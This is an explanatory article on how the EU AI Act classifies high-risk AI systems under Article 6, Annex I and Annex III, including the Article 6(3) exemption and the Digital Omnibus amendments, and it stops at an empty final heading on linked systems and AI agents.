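# High-risk AI systems under the EU AI Act: Article 6, Annex I and Annex III

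## What "high-risk" means, and how regulated products qualify

The EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence and has been in force since 1 August 2024. It bans a few practices and imposes its heaviest ongoing duties for "high-risk" systems. Some other systems, such as chatbots, are subject only to transparency duties, and the Act leaves the rest largely unregulated.

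An AI system can be high-risk in two ways. Article 6(1) covers AI in goods such as lifts, toys and medical devices, which the EU product safety legislation listed in Annex I already regulates. Article 6(2) covers sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as screening job applicants. Article 6(3) exempts some of these uses, but the exemption does not apply to AI covered by Article 6(1).

### The basic terms

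Most of the duties fall on the provider, which is whoever develops an AI system, or has it developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under their own name. A deployer is whoever uses a system under their own authority in a professional capacity, such as an employer or a bank. A deployer, importer or distributor takes on the provider's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk. The law firm CMS's *Guide on AI Omnibus* (2026) gives the example of a company that repurposes Microsoft Copilot in this way.

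Classification depends heavily on intended purpose, meaning the use the provider specifies in the instructions, sales materials and technical documentation. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May 2026, a system marketed as useful for almost anything counts as intended for high-risk uses unless its provider excludes those uses clearly and consistently across all its materials. Excluding them only in the terms of service is not enough. The guidelines are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission planned to adopt a final version by the end of 2026, according to the compliance vendor Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026).

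The product route also relies on an older procedure called conformity assessment, which shows that a product meets its legal requirements. The manufacturer of a lift or a pressure vessel, for example, must complete one before selling it in the EU. Most of the product laws in Annex I draw on a common set of these procedures, called modules and lettered A to H. Under module A, the manufacturer checks and documents its own product. Most other procedures involve a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has designated to carry out third-party assessments. Legislators are supposed to match the module to the danger and complexity of the product, so module A suits simple goods that pose little risk.

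A manufacturer that follows a harmonised standard, which is a European technical standard, is presumed to comply with the law once the standard's reference appears in the EU's Official Journal. For some products, including certain toys and machines, a manufacturer that applies such standards in full may use module A, which does not require a notified body. This option has led to the main legal dispute about Article 6(1).

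### When the rules start

The high-risk rules will apply to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027 and to Annex I systems from 2 August 2028. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed these dates from 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027 respectively. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first of the original dates.

Its recitals attribute the delay to the late arrival of technical standards, national authorities and arrangements for conformity assessment. The European standards bodies had missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026. The Commission had first proposed to make the start date depend on whether such support was ready. Negotiators replaced that mechanism with fixed dates, as the law firm A&O Shearman explains in *Digital Omnibus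 on AI* (2026). The rules will therefore start on those dates even if the standards are unfinished.

The digital rights network EDRi opposed the AI Omnibus as a whole. EDRi's *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) objects that legislators reopened key parts of the Act before those parts had begun to apply, and presented deregulation as technical simplification. The missing standards largely justify the new dates, but they are a much weaker reason for the substantive changes made at the same time, some of which alter the product test.

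Under the amended Article 111(2), a high-risk system that reaches the market before the rules start has to comply only if its design changes significantly afterwards. The Omnibus recitals apply this to the type and model rather than to each unit, so a manufacturer that lawfully sells one unit of a lift controller in July 2028 can go on selling identical units for years without meeting the high-risk requirements. This gives manufacturers a reason to launch early and then avoid significant design changes. However, providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design hasn't changed.

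### The two conditions in Article 6(1)

A system is high-risk under Article 6(1) only if it meets two conditions. It must be a product covered by one of the laws in Annex I, or be intended as a safety component of such a product, and the product must require a third-party conformity assessment. It makes no difference how the AI reaches the customer. The European Commission's draft covers software updates, add-ons and remote services as well as AI built in at the factory.

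Diagnostic software can be a medical device in its own right, so it can qualify as high-risk without being a safety component of another product. Under guidance from the Medical Device Coordination Group (2025), a body of national regulators, such software is high-risk if medical device law requires a notified body to assess it.

In most other cases the argument will be about what counts as a "safety component". Under Article 3(14) of the Act, a component qualifies if it fulfils a safety function or, whatever its purpose, if its failure or malfunction endangers the health and safety of persons or property. The provider largely controls whether the first test is met, because safety function depends on intended purpose. The failure test depends on how the product behaves when something goes wrong, and the evidence for that is in the system's architecture and failure modes.

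The European Commission's draft illustrates the difference with two kinds of household AI. The first tunes combustion in a gas appliance to save energy, which is not a safety function. It is still a safety component if the appliance's design means that a malfunction could produce carbon monoxide, a fire or an explosion. The second schedules heating around a household's habits. It is not a safety component, because its failure leaves the occupants cold or paying more for energy.

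The appliance's design can affect whether its software counts as a safety component. If one boiler has an independent cut-off that shuts the burner down whenever combustion becomes unsafe, and another relies on the AI alone, then on the draft's reasoning the same software could be a safety component in the second boiler but not in the first. The heating example is also less clear-cut than it looks. In a footnote, the Commission allows that a thermostat may qualify in some designs and conditions of use, particularly where children or vulnerable people are involved. For example, a scheduler that switches off a frail person's heating in January could harm their health.

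Other examples in the draft follow the same pattern:

| AI system | Purpose | Result of failure | Safety component? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera system that stops a robot when a person comes near | Preventing injury | Injury | Yes, by purpose |
| Control of lift-door timing | Efficient operation | Injury | Yes, by failure |
| Targeting of chemical spraying on farmland | Using less chemical | Harm to people nearby | Yes, by failure |
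| Music recommendations in a connected toy | Entertainment | Nothing dangerous | No |

The danger has to be more than theoretical, and reputational damage or purely financial loss does not count. Failure covers a wide range of faults: false alarms, missed detections, slow responses, and performance that drifts over time.

### What the Omnibus changed in the test

The Commission published its draft two months before the Omnibus became law, and the Omnibus changed both Article 6 and the definition in Article 3(14). Under the new definition, a component has a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce dangers to people or property. A new Article 6(1a) excludes AI used solely for non-safety aspects of user assistance, performance optimisation, service efficiency, automation, convenience or quality control. Article 6(1b) reverses this exclusion for any system whose failure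 or malfunction would endanger health and safety.

Most of this puts the Commission's reading into law, and both household examples are classified as before. The law firm DLA Piper offers a similar pair under the new text: AI that optimises a factory's energy use may fall outside if its failure only reduces efficiency, but the same reasoning does not apply to AI that detects dangerous overheating and triggers a shutdown.

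Two differences in wording could still cause trouble. The draft includes systems whose failure "could" endanger people, whereas Article 6(1b) uses "would", which may require a closer link between the fault and the harm. Article 6(1b) also omits the reference to property that is still in Article 3(14). For example, a washing machine's AI might save water but flood the kitchen if it fails. Damage to property was enough under the old text, but a provider can now argue that Article 6(1a) excludes the system and that Article 6(1b) does not bring it back into scope. The European Parliament's summary of the amendment still mentions property, which suggests that legislators did not mean to drop it.

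Under Article 6(1c), a product no longer meets the assessment condition if it needs third-party assessment solely because of risks other than those to health and safety, such as interference with radio signals. This matters for connected household goods, many of which fall under the EU's radio equipment law.

According to *Recital 166* of the Act, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, a product that fails either condition must still be safe, with the EU's general product safety law as a backstop.

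### Does a product stay high-risk if its maker may assess it?

Some product laws let a manufacturer avoid the notified body by applying harmonised standards. In its draft, the European Commission says that such a product still "requires" third-party assessment. It argues that the choice of module gives manufacturers flexibility in how they demonstrate compliance, but no say over how risky their product is. The Commission bases its view on the legislator's decision to put the product under enhanced scrutiny, and it treats self-assessment with mandatory standards as equivalent to a third-party check.

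The Commission's main support is recital 15 of the Toys Safety Regulation, which the EU adopted in November 2025. The recital states that where a toy's manufacturer can opt out of third-party assessment by applying harmonised standards, its choice should not affect whether the toy is high-risk under the AI Act.

The objection comes from the wording of Article 6(1)(b), which the European Commission's *Article 6* page reproduces. The product must be one that "is required to undergo a third-party conformity assessment". If a manufacturer can lawfully do without a notified body, it is not required to use one in the ordinary sense of the word. Article 6(1) does not mention equivalent mechanisms. A recital can explain a law but cannot change it, and this recital belongs to a different law that covers only toys.

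Recital 15 alone would probably not be enough to defeat the objection, but Article 43(3) of the Act also supports the Commission's reading, and more strongly since the Omnibus amended it. It now provides that classification as high-risk does not affect a manufacturer's choice of procedure, including any option to rely on harmonised standards. This implies that a product can be high-risk even if its manufacturer has the option to self-assess. On the objectors' reading, there would be hardly any such products, and the provision would have almost no effect. The Commission's conclusion therefore looks right, although Article 43(3) supports it better than the Commission's argument about equivalent mechanisms does. Legislators could have settled the matter by amending the word "required" but left it in place, so the Court of Justice may still have to decide.

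If the Commission is right, a toymaker that self-assesses must still meet every high-risk requirement that applies to its AI. Article 43(3) also lets manufacturers self-assess only if they apply harmonised standards or common specifications covering all the Act's technical requirements for high-risk systems. By October 2026, only one harmonised standard for high-risk AI had been published, and it dealt with quality management.

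### How practitioners manage the test

*Self-Service or Not?* (Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner, 2025) offers some evidence on how people without legal training cope with these questions. The researchers turned the Act's classification rules into an online questionnaire and tried it on 78 practitioners. They watched 11 of them classify real systems from their own work, including software that automates heating and ventilation in buildings and video analysis that detects fights on trains. The other 67 used the questionnaire unobserved while it logged their clicks, then filled in a survey.

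Twenty-one of those 67 reported difficulty with particular questions. Nine named the question about whether EU product law covers the system and requires third-party assessment, which is the test in Article 6(1). The observed sessions help explain why. Participants struggled with "safety component", partly because the Machinery Regulation defines it differently, so an engineer who knew one definition could misapply the other without noticing. Participants also had to know the scope and assessment procedures of about 20 laws, which Schnitzer and colleagues consider more than can reasonably be expected of most practitioners.

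These figures measure reported difficulty, not wrong answers. Explanations were optional, so nine is probably an undercount. All the participants worked for one company with more than 100,000 employees. Staff at a small firm might find the test harder because they have fewer colleagues who know product law, or might rarely face it if they make no regulated products. The study also predates the Omnibus, whose new list of non-safety functions should help with cases like the heating software, but the amendments do little to reduce the need to know the sector laws.

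### Sections A and B of Annex I

The test for high-risk status is the same in both sections of Annex I, but the consequences are very different. Section A covers toys, lifts, radio equipment, pressure equipment, gas appliances and medical devices, among others. For these products the Act's high-risk requirements apply directly, and the manufacturer shows compliance as part of the conformity assessment it already has to complete.

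Section B covers vehicles, aircraft, trains and ships. Almost none of the Act applies directly to AI systems in these products. The high-risk requirements are meant to take effect later through each sector's own rules. For instance, the Commission must take them into account when it writes technical rules for aviation. A lane-keeping system in a car can therefore be high-risk under Article 6(1) while its provider has none of the usual high-risk duties under the AI Act itself.

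The Omnibus moved machinery from Section A to Section B of Annex I. Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reports that legislators had expected a deal in late April 2026, but disagreement over the annex delayed it. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* explains that, in principle, a company such as an industrial robot manufacturer will follow a single procedure, instead of having its AI safety component assessed under the AI Act and then the complete machine assessed separately.

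To keep protection at a similar level, the Commission must add health and safety requirements for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation. These must reflect the AI Act's technical requirements and its rules on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents, and they must apply by 2 August 2028. This instruction is firmer than the one for aviation, but it depends on the Commission finishing on time. If the Commission is late, the camera system that stops a robot would still be classified as high-risk, but only the general rules on machine safety would apply to it.

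For the products that remain in Section A, legislators chose a more limited remedy for overlapping rules. The new Article 2(13) lets the Commission limit particular AI Act duties where a sector law already gives equal or better protection, provided that the overall level of protection does not fall. The Commission must adopt the necessary acts by 2 August 2027, specifying the systems and duties concerned, and either the Parliament or the Council can block them. These acts do not change a product's classification, so a medical device that benefits from one remains high-risk but is subject to fewer AI Act duties, because medical device law already covers the same requirements.

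## The uses listed in Annex III

Under Article 6(2), an AI system is high-risk if its intended purpose includes one of the uses listed in Annex III, which has 25 entries in eight areas. The list covers software that screens job applicants or scores borrowers, which is usually not part of a regulated product and so falls outside Article 6(1). A system used in one of the eight areas is high-risk under Article 6(2) only if it matches an entry. Software that plans police patrol shifts, for example, is used in law enforcement but matches none of the entries for that area, so it is not high-risk.

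| Area | One of the listed uses |
|---|---|
| Biometrics | Identifying people remotely by searching a database for their faces |
| Critical infrastructure | Acting as a safety component in the electricity supply |
| Education and training | Deciding who gains admission to a university |
| Employment | Filtering job applications |
| Essential services and benefits | Pricing life or health insurance |
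| Law enforcement | Evaluating the reliability of evidence |
| Migration, asylum and borders | Helping officials examine asylum applications |
| Justice and democratic processes | Helping judges research and apply the law |

The list is exhaustive, so a use that is not on it is not high-risk under Annex III, however much harm it might do. Being on the list does not make a use lawful. The European Commission notes in its draft guidelines that a border agency that wants to use an AI lie detector must still comply with asylum law, data protection law and the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights.

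### How purpose decides the matter

Whether Annex III covers a system depends on its intended purpose, so the same technology can be listed for one use and not for another. A maritime system that detects people in distress is outside the list if it serves only search and rescue, but under the European Commission's draft it is high-risk if its provider also intends it to alert border patrols.

Adding a human reviewer does not take a system outside Annex III. A recruiter may ignore a ranking of candidates, but the software is still intended to rank them. The reviewer's role can matter only for the Article 6(3) exemption, and even there, merely requiring someone to approve the result is not enough. The Act also requires human oversight of every high-risk system, so it would be odd if some oversight made a system no longer high-risk.

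Splitting a product into parts that would not be high-risk on their own does not avoid the high-risk classification. For example, one module might calculate how often visitors on each route overstay their visas, and a simple rules engine, which is not AI, might then apply those rates to named travellers and flag some for extra checks. The European Commission treats the combination as a single high-risk system because together the parts assess the risk that a person poses. It takes the same approach to AI agents whose linked actions serve a listed purpose.

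### Employment

The first employment entry covers AI for "the recruitment or selection of natural persons", in particular for placing targeted job advertisements, filtering applications and evaluating candidates. The second covers AI used after hiring to make decisions on working terms, promotion or dismissal, to allocate tasks based on behaviour or personal traits, or to monitor and evaluate workers.

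Annex III clearly covers a tool that scores CVs and gives a recruiter the top five candidates, but not one that ranks vacancies for a job seeker, although the second may run much the same matching algorithm in reverse. The European Commission bases this distinction on control, since the job seeker starts the process and alone sees the results. By the same reasoning, Annex III also covers an employment agency's system that suggests vacancies to job seekers, because the agency controls which jobs they hear about.

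Whether a system that allocates tasks is high-risk depends on the kind of data it uses. A delivery platform's system is not high-risk if it assigns each order to the nearest courier, but it is high-risk if it withholds delivery slots from couriers who often decline orders, because it is then allocating work based on their behaviour.

The monitoring entry is less settled. It refers to systems that "monitor and evaluate" workers, which the European Commission reads as monitor *or* evaluate. But the Commission reads the entry on exam supervision, which refers to monitoring and detecting prohibited behaviour, as covering only systems that do both. An employer whose software records activity without evaluating it could reasonably question why the Commission interprets "and" differently in the two entries.

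The Act bans some workplace AI rather than classifying it as high-risk. Article 5(1)(f), reproduced in the law firm Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), prohibits systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons.

### Credit

The credit entry covers systems meant "to evaluate the creditworthiness of natural persons or establish their credit score", except those for detecting financial fraud. It covers a system that scores a mortgage applicant from income and payment history, but not one that only values the house offered as collateral, because that system assesses an asset rather than a borrower.

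"Natural persons" are human beings, not companies, and sole traders are a hard case. The European Commission accepts that a sole trader is a natural person even when doing business, but it gives the example of a system that scores the owner of an unincorporated business using only business data, and places it outside the entry. This is difficult to defend because a sole trader has no separate legal personality. The debts of the business are the owner's debts, and a refusal hurts the same person whichever data produced it. Whether the entry applies depends on whose creditworthiness the system evaluates, not on what data it uses. The Commission's position on limited companies is easier to defend. If a bank checks an owner who is backing a company loan, the Commission places that check outside the entry because the company is the main beneficiary.

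The Commission also confines the entry to credit that people need to take part in society, such as ordinary loans, mortgages and overdrafts. It excludes holiday loans, premium credit cards and borrowing to buy securities. This limit comes from a recital and the area's title, which refers to "essential private services", rather than from the entry itself. A provider that relies on this limit must show that its system serves only non-essential products, so a scoring system that handles both mortgages and holiday loans is high-risk.

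### Education

Four entries cover education: admitting or assigning people to institutions, evaluating learning outcomes, assessing what level of education a person should receive, and detecting prohibited behaviour during tests.

For systems that evaluate learning outcomes, the European Commission distinguishes summative evaluation, which leads to a grade or qualification, from formative evaluation, which gives students feedback as they learn. Annex III covers a system that proposes exam grades but not one that coaches pronunciation. It also covers a learning assistant that mostly coaches students if teachers rely on its reports when they decide final grades.

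The Act's wording gives this distinction little support. The entry covers the evaluation of learning outcomes "including when those outcomes are used to steer the learning process", which is a fair description of software that picks the next exercise based on the last answer. The Commission places such adaptive software outside the list because it generally makes no final decision about a student's path. This may be sensible, since few people would want a spelling app regulated as strictly as an exam-marking system. But the exclusion comes from non-binding guidelines, and a court could read the entry more broadly.

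Annex III covers software that watches students for cheating during an exam but not software that checks a submitted essay for plagiarism, because the entry applies only to tests and the student wrote the essay unsupervised. This distinction is strange, since a false accusation could end a student's degree in either case.

### Migration and border control

The migration entries cover four uses by or on behalf of public authorities: detecting lies, assessing the risk posed by people who enter or want to enter a member state, examining asylum, visa and residence applications, and detecting or identifying people.

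A risk assessment falls within the list only if it concerns a person. The European Commission gives the example of a system that reads number plates and measures journey times. The system is high-risk if it flags a named traveller as a migration risk because the journey took unusually long, but not if it only sends slow vehicles to a technical inspection, even if guards then routinely check the passengers. The traveller might notice no difference between the two uses. An authority that wanted a personal risk score without the duties could try to present it as vehicle logistics, and an inspector would need to know how guards used the alerts to prove otherwise.

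An automated passport gate that compares a traveller's face with their passport photo performs verification, which confirms that people are who they claim to be and is excluded from Annex III. If the gate also searches a criminal database for the face, the Commission classifies it as remote biometric identification, which Annex III lists under biometrics. The Act defines this as identifying people without their active involvement. A traveller who stops and looks into the camera is involved in the passport check, so the Commission's view presumably depends on treating the database search as a separate operation in which the traveller takes no part.

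### Law enforcement

The law enforcement entries apply to systems for police, prosecutors, prisons and similar authorities, and for those acting on their behalf. They cover assessing a person's risk of becoming a victim of crime, detecting lies, evaluating the reliability of evidence, assessing the risk that a person will offend or reoffend, and profiling people during criminal investigations.

Annex III covers a system that helps probation officers estimate whether a prisoner will reoffend, but not one that forecasts burglaries by neighbourhood, because those predictions concern places. Article 5(1)(d) bans systems that rely solely on profiling or personality traits to predict whether someone will commit a crime. The ban does not apply to the probation system because the prisoner's conviction is a verifiable fact that already links them to a crime.

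The European Commission places an accounting firm's AI system for detecting money laundering outside the law enforcement entries, because the firm is meeting its own legal obligation and so acts on its own behalf. If the police asked the firm to help investigate a particular suspect, it would be acting for them, and its software would be high-risk if it profiled people or matched another entry. A wrongly flagged client could come to the attention of the police in either case. The distinction still has a rationale, since legislators listed law enforcement because of the state's power to watch, arrest and detain people.

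### General-purpose systems and disclaimers

A chat assistant can rank CVs or mark essays even if nobody designed it to do so. The Act calls such a product a general-purpose AI system, meaning one that is based on a general-purpose model and can serve a variety of purposes. The European Commission treats such a system as intended for high-risk uses, particularly those that are feasible and reasonably foreseeable, unless its provider consistently excludes high-risk uses.

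A disclaimer alone is not enough, because the provider's other materials can contradict it. For example, an assistant's terms of service might forbid its use in recruitment while the provider's website promotes that use by showing a manager asking the assistant to pick the best of 40 CVs.

The Commission's approach has a legal weakness, because the Act treats reasonably foreseeable misuse as separate from intended purpose. The Commission comes close to treating a provider's silence about a foreseeable use as an intention to allow it, and a provider could answer that it never specified that use. Without some such rule, however, vague marketing would be the easiest way to avoid the high-risk duties.

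### When a customer becomes the provider

Even if a vendor has effectively excluded recruitment, an employer may still set up the assistant to score applicants. Doing so makes the system high-risk and gives the employer a provider's duties under Article 25(1). If the vendor had never excluded recruitment, the assistant would have been high-risk from the start, and the employer would have been only its deployer. The vendor's sales materials can therefore determine which of the two has the heavier duties.

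Article 25(2) normally requires the original provider to cooperate with the new provider and give it the necessary information. This duty does not apply if the original provider clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. The employer could then be responsible for a system it did not build, without the documents it needs to show that the system complies.

It is also unclear how much a customer has to do before Article 25 applies. Building a CV-scoring tool on top of an assistant is surely enough, but a recruiter who pastes in ten CVs and asks for a ranking may not have modified anything. The European Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25.

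### The case for and against a closed list

A list of high-risk uses gives providers more certainty than a rule requiring each of them to assess its own system's risk, because a provider can compare its product with 25 entries before selling it. The European Commission also defends the list as proportionate, since most AI systems in the eight areas are not subject to the high-risk duties.

*Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (Gasiola, Cen and Zufall, 2026) gives another reason not to let providers classify their own systems: "risk hacking", in which companies manipulate what they measure so that their systems land in a lower class. The Act defines risk as a combination of the probability and severity of harm, but the Commission has published no method for calculating it, and it is far from obvious how to quantify harm to a fundamental right. The paper's warning is about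 the discretion that providers still have, including under Article 6(3), but a general duty to assess their own risk would give them far more.

The legal scholar Martin Ebers argues in *Truly Risk-Based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that closed, predefined categories are a poor substitute for assessing risk case by case. Some of the boundaries support this criticism. The list includes AI that prices life or health insurance but not AI that prices car insurance, even though someone in a remote village may be unable to work without a car. The Commission reads the recruitment entry as covering websites that rank self-employed tradespeople for householders. That makes sense for a dominant platform that tradespeople depend on for their livelihoods, but much less for a small local site that brings them an occasional job.

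The list also gives less certainty than it appears to. The Commission's draft devotes more than 140 pages to Annex III, and some of the draft's interpretations fit the wording badly. A list still seems the better starting point, because it limits disputes to AI systems near a boundary, while a case-by-case test would extend them to every system. But the list will go out of date unless someone corrects it.

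### How the Commission can change the list

Article 7 allows the Commission to add or modify uses in the Annex III list through delegated acts, a form of secondary legislation that the Parliament or the Council can block. A new use must fall within one of the eight existing areas and pose a risk at least as great as that of the uses already listed. The Commission can remove a use only if it no longer poses a significant risk and removing it would not lower the overall level of protection. Article 112(1) requires the Commission to review the list every year.

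The Commission can add uses only within the eight existing areas. It could probably add car insurance as an essential private service. A companion app that chats by text with lonely teenagers fits none of the areas, so legislators would have to amend the Act to put it on the list.

The Commission does not appear to have used this power. In its May 2026 draft, the Commission describes the power but mentions no changes made under it, and the entries it interprets are those that legislators adopted in 2024.

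### How many systems are high-risk?

In its 2021 impact assessment, the Commission expected 5% to 15% of AI applications to be high-risk. appliedAI, a German initiative that promotes the use of AI in business, tested this estimate in 2023 by classifying 106 enterprise AI systems. It found that 18% were high-risk and 42% were not, but it could not classify the remaining 40%. The high-risk share of its sample could therefore be anywhere from 18% to 58%.

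Both estimates are out of date because they relied on drafts of the Act that lacked the final version of the Article 6(3) exemption, and the Omnibus has since narrowed the product route. appliedAI's sample was also not random, so its 18% is a weak guide to AI in general. The 40% figure is more informative because it shows how often people who had studied the rules closely could not apply them with confidence.

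Any such percentage also counts each system equally, whether it is a chat assistant with hundreds of millions of users or a CV filter at a single firm. If the Commission's approach to general-purpose systems stays in place, how a few large vendors word their exclusions could matter more than the share of systems on the list.

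## The Article 6(3) exemption and the dispute over it

Article 6(3) exempts AI systems covered by Annex III from the high-risk class if they play only a minor part in a decision, such as software that sorts applications by type, and do not profile people. Lawyers often call this exemption the filter. Each provider decides whether its system qualifies, and no authority has to agree before the system goes on sale.

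### How the exemption arose

The Commission's 2021 proposal had no such exemption, so every system intended for a listed use was high-risk. The Council of the European Union, which represents the member states' governments, and the European Parliament both wanted to soften this, but in different ways. The Council's negotiating note of 25 September 2023, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council*, sets their versions side by side.

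In December 2022 the Council proposed to exempt a system if its output was "purely accessory" to a decision and therefore unlikely to lead to a significant risk. The Council's examples were document management and translation for informational purposes. The case for an exemption rests largely on software like this, which people use around sensitive decisions but which has almost no effect on those decisions.

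The Parliament's version of June 2023 made a listed system high-risk only if it posed a significant risk of harm. A provider that thought its system posed no such risk would have had to notify the national authority and give reasons, perhaps on a single page. The authority would then have had three months to object. The provider could have started selling at once, but it would have risked a fine if it had misclassified the system and started selling it within those three months.

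The compromise of September 2023 was closer to the Council's version. Listed systems would be high-risk by default, but a provider could exempt a system that met any of three conditions. The compromise replaced prior notification with a written self-assessment, registration in a database and random checks by the authorities. It also ruled out the exemption for any system that profiled people, whereas the Council had said only that profiles were not "typically" accessory. The Parliament still wanted to change the conditions to give providers more flexibility.

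Negotiators failed to reach agreement on 2 and 3 October, according to a second Council of the European Union note with the same title, dated 17 October 2023. On 13 October, the Parliament's Legal Service produced a paper on the classification rules. Digital Watch's *EU’s AI Act* reports that members of the Parliament kept the exemption despite a legal opinion that expressed reservations about it. Schmalenberger (2023) asked the Parliament for a copy of the paper in *The EU Parliament’s legal office opinion on high-risk classification ‘filters’*, a published request for access to documents. The Parliament replied that its Legal Service had issued no formal opinion, only an informal "non-paper".

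The final Act has a fourth condition, on detecting patterns in past decisions. It also drops the September text's requirement that procedural tasks be "of low complexity". The Parliament therefore seems to have won some of the flexibility it wanted.

### The four conditions

A system has to meet only one of the four conditions. These examples come from the European Commission's draft guidelines or follow from their reasoning:

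| Condition | Exempt | Not exempt |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow procedural task | Sorting school applications by the grade applied for | Ranking the applications |
| Improving completed human work | Flagging contradictions in a finished decision | Proposing a substantially different decision |
| Detecting patterns or deviations in past decisions | Comparing completed benefit checks with earlier ones for quality control | Deriving criteria from past decisions and proposing a new assessment |
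| Preparatory task | Finding the legal provisions relevant to a benefits claim | Recommending whether to grant the claim |

The first and last conditions overlap, but a preparatory task has to come before the assessment, while a narrow procedural task can also take place during it. *EU AI Act Unpacked #32* (2026), by the law firm Freshfields, gives another example from the draft, in which a tool that writes job descriptions from a recruiter's own specifications is exempt because it has no meaningful influence on who gets the job.

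The Commission's reading of the second condition is difficult to apply. In its draft guidelines, the Commission accepts software that flags errors in finished work, but it also says that an improvement should not change the legal or economic position of the people affected. Suppose an official refuses a benefit after miscounting the claimant's months of work, then grants it after the software flags the mistake. Under a literal reading of the draft, the software would not qualify for the exemption, even though it did exactly what it was meant to do. The Commission probably means that the software must not change the result by itself, and it could easily clarify this in the final guidelines.

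The third condition allows software the most influence. A system may compare an official's completed assessment with earlier ones, and the official may then change the result, as long as there is "proper" human review. The European Commission takes proper review to mean that the reviewer must consider the software's alert and re-examine the evidence behind the original assessment. The system must therefore explain the discrepancy it has found.

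### Why profiling always defeats the exemption

A system that profiles people is high-risk even if it meets one of the four conditions. Under the definition the Act takes from EU data protection law, profiling is automated processing of personal data to evaluate personal aspects of an individual, such as health, reliability or performance at work. AI processing is always automated, so most arguments will be about whether the system evaluates a person. Sorting people by age or height is not necessarily an evaluation. A customs system does not profile anyone when it uses routing and payment data to estimate whether a consignment breaks import rules, because it is assessing goods.

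The absolute rule fits the purpose of the exemption, which is to exempt software that does not affect the substance of a decision. In most listed uses, that substance is a judgement about someone's ability or reliability. The rule also settles the cases that matter most to the public, because systems that score job applicants, borrowers or prisoners evaluate individuals, so their providers cannot use the exemption.

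A system that profiles people loses the exemption, no matter whom it profiles. The European Commission gives the example of software that compares hiring decisions with past patterns and also evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics. This software loses the exemption even if it profiles no candidates.

This is hard to reconcile with Recital 53 of the Act, which illustrates the third condition with a system that detects anomalies in a teacher's grading. A named teacher's grading record is personal data, and checking it for anomalies looks much like evaluating the teacher's work. The Commission's example of benefit checks suggests a solution, because it excludes any evaluation of staff performance. On that approach, a provider could sell the grading software for finding marks that need a second look, but not for appraising teachers. The same report could serve either purpose, so an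 authority would need to examine closely how the provider described and sold the product.

### A worked example: software for visa files

Suppose a company sells consulates software that scans visa files, converts them into searchable text, sorts the documents into fixed folders such as "travel itinerary" and marks exact duplicates. Annex III lists helping authorities examine visa applications as a use, so the software is high-risk unless it qualifies for the exemption. The European Commission accepts that it could qualify because its tasks are narrow and procedural, as long as it does not hide documents, rank them in a way that evaluates them or suggest next steps.

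In a second version, the software also labels each document "useful" or "less useful". This version loses the exemption because the label is a judgement about the evidence. A busy official may never open an employer's letter marked "less useful". The software does not meet the other conditions either, because no official has yet completed an assessment that it could improve or compare with earlier ones, and the labels go beyond preparation by evaluating the evidence in an individual case.

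A third version also scores the applicant's credibility. This is profiling, because the software uses personal data to evaluate a person's reliability. For the second version, the provider could have argued that the labels were too trivial to influence anyone. That argument fails here because profiling rules out the exemption however little influence the score has.

Even the first version depends on details. The Commission refers only to *exact* duplicates. Software that also marked near-duplicates might lead an official to overlook a corrected bank statement because it resembled the faulty original. A simple task can also cause harm if the software does it badly. The Commission would exempt a system that detects incomplete forms so that the authority can return them, but an applicant whose form is returned by mistake could miss a deadline. Article 6(3) has no equivalent of the test in Article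 6(1), under which an AI component in a product can be high-risk because of what happens when it fails.

### Is meeting one condition enough?

Article 6(3) exempts a listed system that does not pose a "significant risk" of harm, including by not "materially influencing" the outcome of decisions, and then sets out four conditions. According to the European Commission, a system that meets one of these conditions needs no separate risk assessment, even if some risk remains. The text could also be read as requiring a provider both to meet a condition and to show that the remaining risk is not significant, but the Commission rejects that reading.

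Gasiola and colleagues, by contrast, say that the provision requires a concrete risk assessment, and they treat the conditions as indications that a system poses no significant risk. On this reading, a provider might claim the exemption for a low-risk system that meets none of the conditions. That would be hard to defend, because it would bring back something close to the Parliament's 2023 test, which legislators replaced with specific conditions. Article 6(6) also empowers the Commission to add conditions if there is evidence that some listed systems pose no significant risk. The Commission would hardly need this power if those systems were already exempt.

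The stronger arguments favor the stricter reading, under which a provider must meet a condition and also show that the risk is low. For example, a tool that translates an asylum seeker's documents before an official reads them probably performs a preparatory task, but a mistranslated date could make a true account look false. The tool is exempt under the Commission's reading, while the stricter reading would require its provider to find out how often such errors could change the outcome of a case.

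The Commission reads the Article 6(3) conditions narrowly because they are exceptions to rules that protect fundamental rights. It also interprets them by considering whether a system materially influences decisions. Under recital 53, a system has no material influence if it does not affect the substance, and thereby the outcome, of a decision. These two approaches are compatible if material influence only helps decide what counts as "narrow" or "preparatory", but they would conflict if it became a fifth condition for every system. It cannot be an absolute requirement, because the third condition allows software to influence a result after proper human review.

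The Commission's reading fits the Act better, because Article 6(3) applies the exemption where a system meets *any* of the conditions. Under this reading, some systems whose errors could do serious harm will be exempt. A cautious provider should still explain in writing why its system does not materially influence decisions, although the draft does not list this among what the written assessment should contain.

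The Commission may still change its position. The guidelines were due on 2 February 2026, according to IAPP's *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*, but the draft did not appear until 19 May. Secure Privacy reports that the Commission then extended the consultation by a month, to 23 July. Freshfields expected another round of public comments and further discussion with the AI Board of member state representatives before adoption. The Commission does not appear to have adopted a final version by early December 2026. Secure Privacy expects authorities to use the Commission's reading as their starting point, so a provider that departs from it will need to document its reasons well.

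### Linked systems and AI agents

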